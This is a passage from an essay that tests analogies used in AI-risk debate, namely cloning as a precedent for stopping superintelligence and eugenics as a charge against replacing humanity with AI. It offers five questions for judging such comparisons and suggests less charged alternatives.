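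Hatz's sample probably makes the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is. She included only works that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI, which leaves out scholars who thought the comparison hopeless and wrote about something else. Her argument is still good, and it applies to cloning. Negotiators working on superintelligence can learn from the failed UN treaty on cloning, which some countries tried to make too broad, even if AI and cloning have nothing else in common.

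A comparison that is good for suggesting ideas can be bad for judging them. The cloning treaty may prompt a negotiator to ask whether a proposed AI ban covers too much, but the negotiator would have to examine the ban itself to find out.

### Testing two sentences

Caplan's demand for precision and the conditions for a good argument from analogy suggest five questions to ask about any such comparison:

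1. What claim does it make?
2. What do the two cases share?
3. Why does the shared feature matter to the claim?
4. What is the most damaging difference?
5. Would a less charged example do the same job?

Tegmark says something close to "We stopped human cloning, so we can stop superintelligence", which claims that people can refuse AI. Both technologies seemed to promise great power, many people objected to them, and nobody is known to have completed either. If the objections are the reason nobody has cloned a child, objections to superintelligence might have the same effect.

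The difference in demand weakens the cloning comparison most, because opponents of human cloning faced little demand for it. Saying that cloning was "stopped" could also mislead listeners into thinking that a worldwide ban stopped it, when no such ban exists.

Other examples would serve better than cloning. The ban on blinding lasers shows just as well that people can refuse a technology in advance. Chemical weapons are a better example of people restraining something that governments badly want, although armies had used them before the bans. The reason to replace cloning is accuracy, not politeness, since none of these comparisons is an accusation. A speaker who wants to keep the cloning example could say, truthfully and without promising anything about superintelligence, "Scientists could probably clone a child by now, and nobody is known to have done it, so a technology is not inevitable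 just because it is possible."

"Replacing humanity with AI is digital eugenics" sums up Torres's view. The main claim is that replacing humanity would be wrong for the same reason as eugenics. Listeners may also take it to mean that the people involved are the heirs of eugenicists, or that they would harm the same victims, so a careful speaker would say whether either is intended. Eugenics and replacing humanity with AI are alike in that some people rank one kind of being above another and want the kind they rank higher to take over. This similarity matters because eugenicists used their ranking to decide whose children should exist.

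The most damaging difference is that an AI that replaced humanity would replace everyone, including its makers. The sentence is also unfair if the speaker aims it at the whole industry.

Whether a less charged example would work depends on the objection. Suppose a government decides that a dam's electricity will benefit more people than the flood will harm, so it floods an inhabited valley without asking the residents. If the objection to replacing humanity is that nobody asked the people who would lose everything, critics can use the dam example to make that point without mentioning the Nazis. The example also fits a company that risks a catastrophe it does not want.

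The dam analogy leaves out the ranking, though, since the planners need not think that the people in the valley are inferior. Shiller's case for having artificial children instead of natural ones is an argument about whose children should exist, and eugenics is the closest precedent for it. A critic who calls this argument eugenic can say exactly what the two have in common, and can add that Shiller is trying to persuade people and has forced nobody, unlike the officials who ran the sterilisation programmes.
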